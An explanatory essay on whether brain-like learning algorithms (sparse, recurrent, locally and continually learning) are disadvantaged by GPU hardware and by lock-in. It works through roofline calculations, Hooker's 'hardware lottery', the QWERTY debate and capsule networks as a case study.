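# Hardware, capital and software lock-in: can brain-like learning algorithms compete with scaled language models?

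## What the hardware runs well and what brain-like algorithms need

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers called weights. Most of the industry now improves them by training and running large networks with ever more computing power, an approach called the scaling paradigm. Today most of these networks are transformer language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The chips, data centers and software that companies have bought for this purpose are very good at dense matrix multiplication and much worse at most other operations.

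A smaller group of researchers works on brain-like algorithms, which are learning methods that share features with the brain, such as sparse activity, recurrence and local learning. These tend to run badly on the chips used for language models. So when a brain-like method trails a language model, the method may be worse, or it may be a decent method running on unsuitable hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software. Telling a worse method from a poorly matched one requires some knowledge of what the chips do.

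### A layer is a table of weights

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight of its own, and adds up the results. Here is a layer with three inputs and two units:

| | Weight for input 1 | Weight for input 2 | Weight for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Unit B | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the inputs are 1, 2 and 4, unit A gives 2×1 − 1×2 + 0.5×4 = 2, and unit B gives 0×1 + 3×2 + 1×4 = 10. If the inputs are 0, 3 and 2, A gives −2 and B gives 11. A matrix multiplication does this for many input lists together, multiplying a table of inputs by a table of weights to get a table of outputs. "Dense" means the computer does every multiplication, including the ones by unit B's zero weight, which cannot affect the answer.

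Between layers, the network applies a simple function to each output. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so A's −2 becomes 0. These steps add little arithmetic. In BERT, an early transformer language model, everything other than matrix multiplication made up 0.2% of the arithmetic, according to *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022), a guide by an engineer on the PyTorch software team.

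Training means finding good weights, and the standard method is backpropagation. Suppose A's output for the first input list was 2 and should have been 3. The error, output minus target, is −1. The method changes each of A's weights in proportion to the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.01, the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 become 2.01, −0.98 and 0.54, and A's output moves to 2.21.

In a deeper network, those three inputs are the outputs of an earlier layer, which needs errors of its own. Backpropagation computes them by multiplying A's error of −1 by A's original weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, which gives −2, 1 and −0.5. It then repeats this step for each earlier layer, back to the first. For a whole layer and many examples, each step is again a matrix multiplication, so a chip that runs a network fast also trains it fast. Training needs more memory, though, because the chip has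 to keep each layer's inputs until the errors come back.

### Why a GPU is fast at this

Graphics processing units (GPUs) have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers call both GPUs and Google's rival TPUs accelerators. *How to Think About GPUs*, part of the 2025 handbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialize in matrix multiplication, joined to fast memory. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 such cores. Its predecessor, the A100, does up to 312 trillion operations a second on matrix multiplication and, by He's figures, at most 19.5 trillion on anything else.

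Speed at arithmetic is only half of it, because the numbers have to get to the arithmetic units first. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a second a chip can move between its main memory and those units. He compares the chip to a factory that has to ship its materials in from a warehouse, and a bigger factory does not help if the trucks are full. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* turns this into a formula. If a chip can compute and fetch at the same time, a job takes at least as long as the larger of two quantities:

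- operations ÷ peak operations per second
- bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

An H100 can do at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. A program therefore has to do about 298 operations for every byte it fetches to keep all the arithmetic units busy. A dot product, which multiplies two long lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, does half an operation per byte.

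Batching solves the problem because the chip fetches the weight table once and applies it to many inputs. Each weight usually takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per input. So a batch of 300 inputs gives the chip about 300 operations per byte of weights, which is just enough. For language models, an input is one token (a word or piece of a word), and the tokens can come from one text or several. The handbook's example is a training run with 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 chips. Each chip then handles about 16,000 tokens at a time, far above the threshold.

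GPUs also run faster when memory access is regular. They do arithmetic in groups of 32 lanes that work in step. One transfer can supply all 32 lanes if they read neighboring numbers, as in a dense table, but 32 scattered numbers may take 32 transfers, with most of the bytes in each unused.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. How To Scale Your Model puts the practical ceiling at 80 to 85% for an H100 and close to 95% for a TPU. Even dense matrix multiplication needs careful programming to get there. Hazy Research (2024), a machine-learning group at Stanford, found that an H100 seemed to top out at around 63% without a set of special instructions. NVIDIA's documentation for one of the memory layouts these instructions need was wrong, and the group took considerable time to work that out. Every kernel, the low-level program that carries out one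 operation on one kind of chip, needs this sort of work, and so far people have done most of it for the operations that transformers use.

### Three features that fit badly

Sparse activity means that most units output zero at any given moment. A GPU gains little from this, because it either multiplies the zeros anyway or uses time and bandwidth finding the scattered numbers that matter. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), a survey of accelerator designs, reports that tracking the positions of irregular zeros adds work and lowers utilization unless both the hardware and the software can handle it. Neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a unit sends a signal, can use extremely little energy, but the survey finds that this advantage shrinks as the units signal more often. The advantage therefore depends on sparse activity in the workload, and converting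 an ordinary dense network into a signaling one can lose some of that sparsity.

In a recurrent network, the state at one step feeds into the next, so the steps of a text have to run one after another, which leaves far fewer inputs to batch together. In the training run above, a transformer can use all 4,096 positions of a text at once. A conventional recurrent network can use only one position per text at each step, which makes 512 inputs across 128 chips, or four per chip. With four inputs against a threshold of 298, a chip could reach only a little over 1% of its peak speed if it had to fetch the weights from main memory at every step. An engineer could do better by running many more texts side by side or by keeping a small weight table in the faster memory inside the chip. Still, the difference in batching helps explain why recurrent networks lost ground once transformers arrived.

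Local learning changes each connection according to signals available near it, without an error sent back from the network's output. If a network keeps learning this way while in use, each copy soon has its own weights, and the chip can no longer load one weight matrix and use it for many inputs. How To Scale Your Model includes this case as an exercise, with a different matrix for every item in the batch. The number of operations per byte loaded is then a small constant, however large the batch, so memory speed always limits the program. On an H100 with two-byte weights, the constant is about one, which allows about 3.35 trillion operations a second, or a third of 1% of peak. NVIDIA lists a memory speed of 19.2 trillion bytes a second for its newer Rubin GPU, but the same calculation for Rubin gives only about 2% of what an H100 can do with shared weights.

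Brain-like algorithms fit current hardware badly when each copy of the model learns continually and separately, as brains do. Local learning rules don't cause this problem by themselves, because researchers can add up the local changes over a batch and apply them together, as in backpropagation, which makes the work ordinary matrix multiplication.

It is less clear how much of this applies to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that uses the same kind of learning algorithms as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, defines such systems by their "principles of learning and cognition", so they need not imitate neurons in detail. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he argues that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain, and he loosely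 compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. On this view, a builder could leave out electrical spikes, and perhaps sparsity too, if they turned out to be biological detail. Continual learning looks harder to drop. Byrnes's *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* puts it close to the center of the safety problem, and it also has the worst numbers of the features above.

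### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when past choices make switching costly, even if an alternative would be as good or better. The idea comes from the economics of increasing returns, where a technology becomes more worthwhile as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events in such a market can lock the economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily reverse this.

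Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a simple numerical example from Arthur. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions each, the payoffs would be equal, and after ninety each, B's would be 31 and A's 19. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and picks A, as does every later adopter, so B is never adopted. People who think brain-like algorithms are underdeveloped are in effect saying that these algorithms are technology B.

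The example depends on two assumptions from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the later article: adopters cannot wait, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real markets have owners with foresight, so B's owner could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. Plenty of AI investors would fund those early losses if they could see B's payoffs. Puffert replies that the cases economists cite usually involve poor foresight, which is common for unproven technologies. Brain-like AI seems a very clear case, since nobody knows the payoffs in the second row of the table, and B's payoff might stay at 4 forever.

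The standard historical example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its type bars would jam less often. Later machines did not have this problem, and by 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. David attributes the lock-in to three causes. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match, the system got cheaper per user as it spread, and investments in typing skills were hard to reverse. He adds that it was cheaper for manufacturers to change a keyboard than for typists to retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

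It is unclear whether QWERTY was much worse than its rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David cites US Navy experiments in which switching to Dvorak recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. Puffert recounts that Liebowitz and Margolis showed those experiments were dubious and pointed to studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of at most 2 to 6%. This weakens the field's most famous example of lock-in, and is a good reason to ask for evidence that an alternative is better before blaming lock-in for its absence.

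In AI, lock-in takes three forms:

- **Hardware.** Chip makers design for dense matrix multiplication because their customers run it, and researchers then favor methods that suit the chips.
- **Capital.** Companies have already paid for their data centers, and running an old machine can cost less than replacing it. Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of path dependence, since it lasts only as long as the equipment.
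- **Tooling.** Kernels, programming frameworks and engineers' habits all assume the current methods. This is the closest match to David's typists.

None of the three makes a switch impossible. The test in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* is whether the present value of the new technology's gains exceeds the cost of switching. Both are hard to estimate for a brain-like algorithm, and a raw count of operations can mislead. A method that needs a tenth as many operations as a transformer, but reaches 1% of a GPU's peak throughput where the transformer reaches 80%, would take eight times as long on the same chip.

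Whether lock-in is holding back a better method has to be judged separately for each method. The first question is whether the method failed in the past because of the hardware, or also did poorly when researchers tested it fairly. The second is how efficiently it runs on a GPU today, and whether a redesign or a better kernel could improve that. If a penalty remains, the last question is whether the method's advantage is large enough to outweigh it, given how much money and talent are already committed to the dominant approach.

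## Deciding whether an idea failed because of its hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) starts from the paradox that machine-learning researchers mostly ignore hardware even though their results depend heavily on it. Hooker wrote the essay at Google Brain, a Google research lab, and describes it as part position paper and part historical review.

Hooker traces the paradox to the history of computing. Early computers did one job each, so their builders designed the program and the machine together. Then general-purpose processors arrived. Chip makers could rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and processors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. A company that spent years on a special chip risked seeing the next ordinary processor overtake it, so few tried. Hardware, software and machine learning became separate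 communities with separate incentives. Machine-learning researchers could not influence chip design, and Hooker thinks it was rational for them to work around the chips they had.

She then applies the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's novel, which holds that an undertaking can fail because just one of the many things it needs is missing. An algorithm needs, among other things, a chip that runs it well and software to write it in. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he struggled to make the parts precisely enough. Nobody developed his ideas further after he died in 1871, and engineers rediscovered them in the next century.

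Hooker's last point is about domain-specific chips, which do a narrow range of jobs very fast. Chip makers turned to them once Moore's law stopped bringing automatic speedups. She cites an estimate that hardware is only worth building if people will use it for more than three years, so designers pick safe targets such as matrix multiplication. Each generation of chips then makes deep learning cheaper to run, and a researcher who tries something else gives up a bigger speed advantage than before. If she is right, the hardware disadvantage of brain-like algorithms has been growing.

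### Neural networks before GPUs

Hooker's main example is deep learning itself. In 1982, Kunihiko Fukushima published an early version of the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten zip codes. Yet most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s.

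She dates backpropagation to 1963, which makes the wait for GPUs four decades long. But the 1963 paper she cites is titled "Learning matrices and their applications", which sounds like a different subject. The wait was still long if it began later. The famous GPU-trained image network of 2012 came 36 years after her next date, 1976, and 23 years after LeCun's result.

Hooker blames the CPU, the standard processor of the period. A CPU does few operations at once and fetches data through a single channel, so matrix multiplication quickly used up its memory bandwidth. Some engineers built machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but each new version needed custom silicon, which was too expensive without a consumer market. GPUs had a consumer market because people bought them for video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that they could also train neural networks.

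Hooker lists the Ring Array Processor, a machine from around 1990, among those designed for logic programming. But the paper she cites calls it a peripheral "for connectionist applications", meaning neural networks. So a few neural-network researchers did have suitable hardware back then, and it did not transform the field. This doesn't refute her argument, since a handful of lab machines is very different from a cheap chip that gets faster every year. But "suitable hardware" has to include a reasonable price, working software and faster successors.

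Hooker's most striking numbers come from 2012 and 2013. Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, she writes, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. However, the abstract of that group's paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), reports training networks with 1 billion parameters on three GPU machines in a couple of days, and shows that 16 machines could handle over 11 billion. Hooker may have been counting the hardware in a single machine. The Register (2013) reported that the GPU system cost much less than Google's.

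This is better than most of the evidence in the essay, because the method and the task stayed roughly the same while the hardware changed. It also shows that the network worked on CPUs, even though they were the wrong hardware. But Google needed 16,000 cores to run it, which almost no one without its budget could afford.

### LISP and Prolog

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI courses expected students to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well. They suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules instead of learning it from examples. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who worked on them used low-level languages such as C++. According to Hooker, no language was clearly suitable until MATLAB added neural-network tools in 1992, and there was no healthy set of tools until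 LUSH and Torch appeared in the 2000s. She argues that this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

LISP looks like Hooker's weakest case. John McCarthy created it for AI programs that manipulate symbols, so at first the research shaped the tool. LISP would have suited symbolic AI whether or not it also held neural networks back, and Hooker has no equivalent of the cat experiment to show whether it did.

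### Capsule networks

The essay's one recent case is capsule networks, an image recognition design that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2017, motivated by the brain's visual system. An ordinary unit outputs one number, roughly how strongly some feature is present, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that something, such as a nose, is in the picture, and its direction encodes that thing's position, size and angle.

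Each capsule then predicts what every capsule in the next layer should look like, by multiplying its arrow by a table of weights. Hinton's group called these predictions votes. If the nose, the eyes and the mouth all predict a face in the same place at the same tilt, there probably is a face. The network finds such agreement with a loop called routing:

1. Add up the votes for each higher capsule, at first with equal weight.
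2. Shrink the total to a length below one.
3. Give more weight to the votes that point the same way as the total, and go back to the start.

A capsule network runs a few rounds of routing for every image. The routing weights are therefore different for each image, and a GPU can't fetch them once and reuse them across a batch. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) profiled capsule networks on GPUs and traced their slowness to this routing loop. The GPU spent its time moving intermediate values to and from main memory and making its parallel units wait for each other.

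While doing research on capsules, Barham and Isard (2019, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*) found that the operations ran reasonably efficiently on a CPU but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Writing a new kernel by hand is hard, so they looked at tools that generate kernels automatically. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic search produced a kernel that was eight times too slow. The best option for capsules was to chain together operations that the TensorFlow and PyTorch frameworks already had, but this copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed. In their view, software teams keep perfecting a few large kernels for established models, and new ideas get harder to try.

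Levi and van der Wilk (2025) write in *SynDaCaTE* that, despite the early excitement about capsule networks, the field has "largely forgotten" them in favor of convolutional networks and transformers. Capsule networks still have small applications. For example, *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) uses them to combine different kinds of data about mortgages.

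### Four questions for judging a case

So it is tempting to conclude that capsule networks lost because of their hardware. Hooker doesn't go that far. She concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that there are few data points. The cat experiment is unusual because someone ran the same idea on both kinds of machine. For most ideas nobody has, and the evidence has to come from less direct questions:

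- Did the idea work at small scale?
- Does its advantage grow with size?
- Did it win once suitable hardware came?
- Did rivals with equal resources fail too?

Small experiments help show whether hardware caused an idea to fail, because a poor match between method and chip makes them slow but rarely impossible. If a method loses on a problem small enough to finish overnight, the failure can't be attributed to the chip. But small tests can wrongly rule out methods that only work well at scale. Language models would have failed such a test, since they were unimpressive when they were small.

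How a method performs at larger scale matters because many methods do well on toy problems. If a method's lead shrinks or reverses with more data or more layers, a faster chip will speed up training without restoring the lead.

A win on suitable hardware is the most convincing evidence that hardware held a method back, but it is also the hardest to get because somebody has to build that hardware. An easier test is to rewrite the method so that existing chips run it well. If the rewritten version keeps the method's essential idea and still loses, the hardware explanation is much weaker.

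Comparing a method with its rivals helps distinguish a bad idea from a hard problem. If every method failed on the computers of the day, one method's failure is weak evidence against it. If a rival succeeded with the same resources, that counts against the method, but the comparison depends on how resources are measured. Giving each method the same number of GPU hours favors the one that runs better on GPUs. It is fairer to give each the same number of training examples, weights or training steps, which don't depend on chip speed. Even then, hardware still has some influence, because researchers can run fewer experiments with a slow method and so tune it less.

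### Objections to Hooker

Hardware affects which algorithms succeed, but people also design chips for the algorithms they already use. At Hot Chips (2019), a conference for chip designers, Google presented its second TPU as "co-designed with ML research". Hooker accepts that the influence runs both ways, and she expected customer demand to correct some of the bias against sparse networks in the next few generations of chips. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing in the blog Computer Architecture Today, warn that designing chips and algorithms around each other leads to ever more specialized chips. But they also credit NVIDIA with making its graphics chips more programmable over time, which proved useful when deep learning came along.

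The demand in this loop comes from customers who already have something that works. Neural networks had to show good results on chips designed for games, and a brain-like method would have to do the same on chips designed for transformers. That is harder because, as Hooker argues, specialization has made chips less flexible, but it's easier in that a company with a promising small result can now raise far more money.

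Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), gives a reason to doubt that luck plays any part in whether an idea succeeds. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers who build human knowledge into their programs do better for a while and then lose. On this view, a method that can't use the cheap computation available lacks the most important property a method can have.

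Sutton's examples support Hooker's argument more than he intended. He notes that the chess programs that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search "with special hardware and software". Hooker describes chess as a rare exception to the neglect of special hardware, because companies would pay for the prestige of beating a human champion. So the method that won by using computation also had a sponsor who paid for suitable hardware. Nor has hardware progress helped all computation equally, since GPUs handle dense arithmetic far more efficiently than scattered memory access.

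Sutton and Hooker can both be right, because they answer different questions. Sutton's argument is a good guide to which method will win on the chips people own. Hooker asks whether another method would have been better on other chips. She worried in 2020 that scaling was running into diminishing returns, and larger transformers have improved enormously since then, which supports Sutton's prediction. That improvement doesn't settle her question, because nobody spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

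Liebowitz and Margolis questioned whether Dvorak was really a better keyboard than QWERTY, and one can similarly question whether capsule networks were a good idea. Hooker shows that they ran badly on accelerators, but not that they were good. The eventual success of neural networks is how we know that hardware had delayed them. Ideas that failed because of hardware and never recovered leave no such evidence, and neither do ideas that failed because they were bad, so her cases can't show how often hardware holds back good ideas.

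### Neural networks pass

Deep networks do well on all four questions. They worked at small scale in 1989, when LeCun's network read zip codes. Their advantage grew with size, and Hooker points to jumps in accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo-recognition benchmark, as networks got deeper in 2011, 2012 and 2015. They overtook rival methods within a few years of researchers adapting GPUs to them. Their main rival, symbolic AI, had the attention of most mainstream researchers from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and programming languages suited to it, but still did not learn to recognize photographs.

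That makes a strong case for a hardware lottery, but hardware doesn't explain the whole delay. According to The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, the old ideas also had to wait for large datasets. The 2013 GPU experiment shows how much the right chip cut the cost of training, but nobody knows what a researcher with a modern GPU and the datasets of 1990 would have achieved.

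### Capsule networks mostly fail

Capsule networks worked at small scale. The original version matched the best results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with fewer weights than a comparable convolutional network. A follow-up by Hinton's group, *Matrix capsules with EM routing*, cut errors by 45% compared with the previous best method on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles.

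The advantage disappeared at larger scale. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, against about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks. Those models probably had much bigger budgets, but Inception V3, a convolutional network from around 2016, reached 78.8% by the figures in Hooker's essay. Earlier researchers had also found that neither adding layers nor the routing loop improved the accuracy of capsule networks.

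Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for the reason by training 121 different capsule architectures on small images. Routing is supposed to use the picture to send each part to the right whole, but in their networks it barely depended on the picture. In one typical example with 16 capsules in each layer before the output, a capsule in the second or third layer had fewer than two effective destinations, so its route was mostly fixed in advance. Many capsules had also stopped responding to anything. On average, only 7 of the 16 in the third layer and about 6 in the fourth still responded. The group traced this to error signals that became too weak for many capsules to learn from, which a faster chip would not have fixed.

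The evidence on suitable hardware is thin. *CapsAcc* (2018) proposed a chip that could run capsule networks, including the routing loop, but only after training, so it couldn't help train a large one. Rewrites for ordinary chips are more relevant. *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (2022) turned routing into a series of efficient table multiplications and handled 1 million capsules in under 18 gigabytes of memory, which a single large GPU can hold. The network behind the 60.07% result had already replaced the loop with a one-pass method based on attention, the central operation in transformers. Both changes reduced the hardware disadvantage, but neither led to a capsule network that could compete on large problems, though nobody has given one the budget of a leading vision model.

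The most useful test, by Levi and van der Wilk, compared a capsule network with a small modern convolutional network. They used artificial images in which lines form characters, so they knew the correct parts of every object. Hinton's group designed capsules for this kind of problem. Both networks had the same training sets, from 100 to 60,000 images, and the same 5,000 training steps, so chip speed made no difference. The convolutional network was significantly more accurate on the smaller sets. When both networks received information about the parts instead of raw images, they did about equally well. So the capsule network was bad at finding the parts, and its special mechanism for assembling them gave it no real advantage.

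They also tested several networks, though not the capsule network, on assembly alone. An attention-based network with at least two layers had less than a tenth of the others' error. If that result holds beyond toy images, the best network for the capsule problem was one that GPUs already ran well.

*Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) cites six studies in which capsule networks beat baseline convolutional networks at classifying images, but such results depend heavily on the baseline. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu compared the two designs component by component and concluded that capsules are not generally better than a well-chosen convolutional network.

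Hardware therefore did hold capsule networks back, but they would probably have lost anyway. Some doubt remains because nobody fixed the dead capsules. Doing so would have taken many experiments, and each one ran slowly on the machines researchers had.

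## Estimating the cost of sparse computation on a GPU

Capsule networks ran slowly on GPUs, but a slowdown can be twofold or a thousandfold. For a sparse method, the size of the slowdown determines whether better software could make it fast enough. A short calculation using two numbers about the method and two about the chip usually gives a rough estimate before anyone writes a kernel.

### The roofline model

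Engineers call the calculation the roofline model. *RooflineBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models on users' own devices, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

This is the earlier rule about computing and fetching, written as a speed. On a graph, the speed climbs with the number of operations per byte until it hits a flat roof at the chip's peak. To apply it to a sparse method:

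1. Count the operations the method cannot skip.
2. Count the bytes the chip must fetch from main memory to do them.
3. Divide the operations by the peak arithmetic speed and the bytes by the memory bandwidth. The longer of the two times is the estimate.

The result is a best case, because real programs also lose time to things like launching kernels and waiting for other parts of the chip.

### A worked example

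The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card from 2022. NVIDIA's specification lists a memory bandwidth of 1,008 billion bytes a second. For multiplying matrices of two-byte numbers, it lists 165.2 trillion operations a second if the chip keeps its running totals in four bytes, and twice that with less precise totals. At the lower rate, which the calculation below uses, the chip must do about 164 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to stay busy.

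A layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 units has 268 million weights, which take up 537 million bytes. That is about seven times the size of the 4090's cache, the faster memory on the chip itself, so the weights have to come from main memory.

The first case is a dense run of the layer on a batch of 512 inputs. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per input, for a total of 275 billion operations, which take 1.66 milliseconds at peak speed. Fetching the weights and moving the inputs and outputs takes 0.57 milliseconds. Arithmetic is the limit, so the job takes 1.66 milliseconds.

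Now suppose that each input uses only 1% of the connections, and a different 1% each time, as in some spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief events. For every active connection, the chip fetches a two-byte weight and a four-byte index, which records where the weight belongs. The batch needs 1.37 billion connections. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds even on the chip's ordinary cores, but fetching the 8.2 billion bytes takes 8.2 milliseconds. The sparse network therefore takes five times as long as the dense one, even though it does a hundredth of the arithmetic.

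The dense network gets through 82.6 trillion connections a second, and the sparse one gets through 168 billion, so each sparse connection costs about 490 times as much. Skipping zeros therefore pays only if fewer than one connection in 490 is active, which is a sparsity above 99.8%. In general:

break-even sparsity = 1 − 1 / (slowdown per connection)

Real dense kernels reach perhaps 60 to 85% of peak, which would reduce the slowdown to between 300 and 400. The example also assumes that the chip never uses a fetched weight twice. With 512 inputs at 1% each, every weight serves about five inputs on average, and a kernel could group those inputs to reuse the weight. This isn't possible if each copy of the network has learned its own weights.

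### Whole memory lines and small batches

Memory delivers bytes in fixed-size lines. If a line is 32 bytes and the program uses only one weight and its index from each, 26 of those bytes are wasted, and the slowdown grows to a factor of about 2,600.

With a batch of one, the dense network also has to fetch every weight for a single use, so it handles only 504 billion connections a second, or 0.6% of the chip's peak.

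| Batch | Bytes fetched per sparse connection | Slowdown per connection | Break-even sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 (weight and index) | 490 | 99.8% |
| Large | 32 (a whole line) | 2,600 | 99.96% |
| One | 6 (weight and index) | 3 | 67% |
| One | 32 (a whole line) | 16 | 94% |

So the network that was five times slower than its dense counterpart in a large batch would be about 33 times faster at a batch size of one. When reading a claimed speedup for a sparse method, it helps to check the batch size first.

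*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that generating a single token takes one to two operations per byte, which leaves most of a GPU idle. Companies that serve many users avoid this by batching requests. A robot or a laptop with one user often can't, so sparse methods have a much better chance there.

In large batches, the slowdown is worse on newer chips. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a work on shrinking language models, reports that memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than peak arithmetic speed between NVIDIA's A100 and H100. Using the H100's figures raises the slowdown from a factor of 490 to about 900.

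### Making the zeros regular

Most remedies have the chip fetch weights in larger groups, so that one index and one memory line serve many connections. This grouping restricts where the network's zeros can be.

Grouping is easy when whole units are inactive, because a unit that outputs zero makes all its outgoing connections irrelevant. *La RoSA* (2025), a method for making a language model's activity sparse, stores each unit's outgoing weights next to each other, so the GPU can read the active units' weights in long stretches. The GPU needs only one index per unit and wastes little of each line. If 90% of a layer's units are inactive, a GPU processing a batch of one could skip nearly 90% of the fetching in that layer.

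Batching reduces this saving. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* that the chip must load the weights of every unit that is active for any input in the batch. If 90% of units are silent for each input, independently of the other inputs, a batch of 8 needs 57% of the weights and a batch of 32 needs 97%.

**Block sparsity** removes weights in small rectangles. With 8 × 8 blocks, one index covers 64 weights, so each connection takes about 2.06 bytes instead of 6. If the blocks are the same for every input, the chip can also reuse them across the batch and do ordinary dense arithmetic inside each one. *Computation on Sparse Neural Networks* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a survey from before the current generation of language models, found that regular patterns run better on existing chips, but that the network often has to keep more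 of its weights to reach the same accuracy.

NVIDIA's matrix cores support a fixed sparsity pattern in which at most two of every four neighboring weights can be nonzero. Each nonzero weight's position takes only two bits to record, and the pattern doubles the 4090's listed speed to 330.4 trillion operations a second. There is no slowdown to overcome, but the gain can't exceed a factor of two.

Accuracy suffers, though. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, compare patterns by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With the better of their two pruning methods, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, a language model, gets:

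| Weights removed | Pattern | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.47 |
| 50% | Anywhere | 6.88 |
| 50% | Two in four | 11.3 |
| 60% | Anywhere | 10.4 |
| 70% | Anywhere | 68.8 |

Both 50% versions have the same number of zeros, but the fixed pattern does much more damage. These models had weights removed after training, and a network trained with the pattern from the start might do better. The table also shows that ordinary language models are far from the sparsity the large-batch estimate requires, since removing 70% of the weights already ruins this one.

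Mixture-of-experts routing is the form of sparsity that fits GPUs best. A layer contains several separate networks, called experts. A small router scores them for each token and sends the token to the top few. Sun and colleagues describe an early version that used two or three experts out of thousands. The chip skips most of the layer's weights for each token, but the computation within each expert is dense, and the chip can batch all the tokens that go to the same expert.

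But routing tokens to experts requires much larger batches. Each expert needs about 164 tokens at once to keep the 4090 busy. The whole batch must therefore have about 660 tokens with 8 experts and 2 per token, or about 5,200 with 256 experts and 8 per token. Some experts can also get more work than others, and Xu and colleagues warn that this imbalance hurts energy efficiency and makes response times less predictable.

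Mixture-of-experts shows that sparse activity alone does not disqualify a method on GPUs. But its sparsity is much coarser than the brain's, because whole blocks of the network switch on and off together. Lomeli and colleagues tried adding finer sparsity inside the experts. In a model with eight experts, silencing 88.6% of the units within each expert raised the prediction loss by about 4%, which was still slightly better than sending each token to one expert instead of two.

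**Chips for sparse tensors** address the memory limit directly. In the worked example, cutting the slowdown from 490-fold to 10-fold would take a memory bandwidth of about 50 trillion bytes a second, some 50 times the 4090's. Cerebras, a chip company, puts a very large amount of memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, and its cores can skip individual zeros. On-chip memory takes up much more silicon per byte than ordinary memory, so a large model may not fit.

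A more extreme design builds the weights into the circuit, as Denton and Schmit (2021) did in *Direct Spatial Implementation of Sparse Matrix Multipliers for Reservoir Computing*. They used an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable wiring. Reservoir computing uses a large recurrent network with random, mostly zero weights, and trains only its output layer. Because the recurrent weights never change, they could leave out the circuitry for every zero. By their formula, multiplying a list of 1,024 numbers by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 28 clock cycles. Their design responded 50 times faster on average than GPU libraries, and up to 86 times faster.

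This is probably the clearest case in which hardware put a sparse, recurrent method at a disadvantage. But the speed depends on fixed weights, so a network that kept learning would need its circuit rebuilt.

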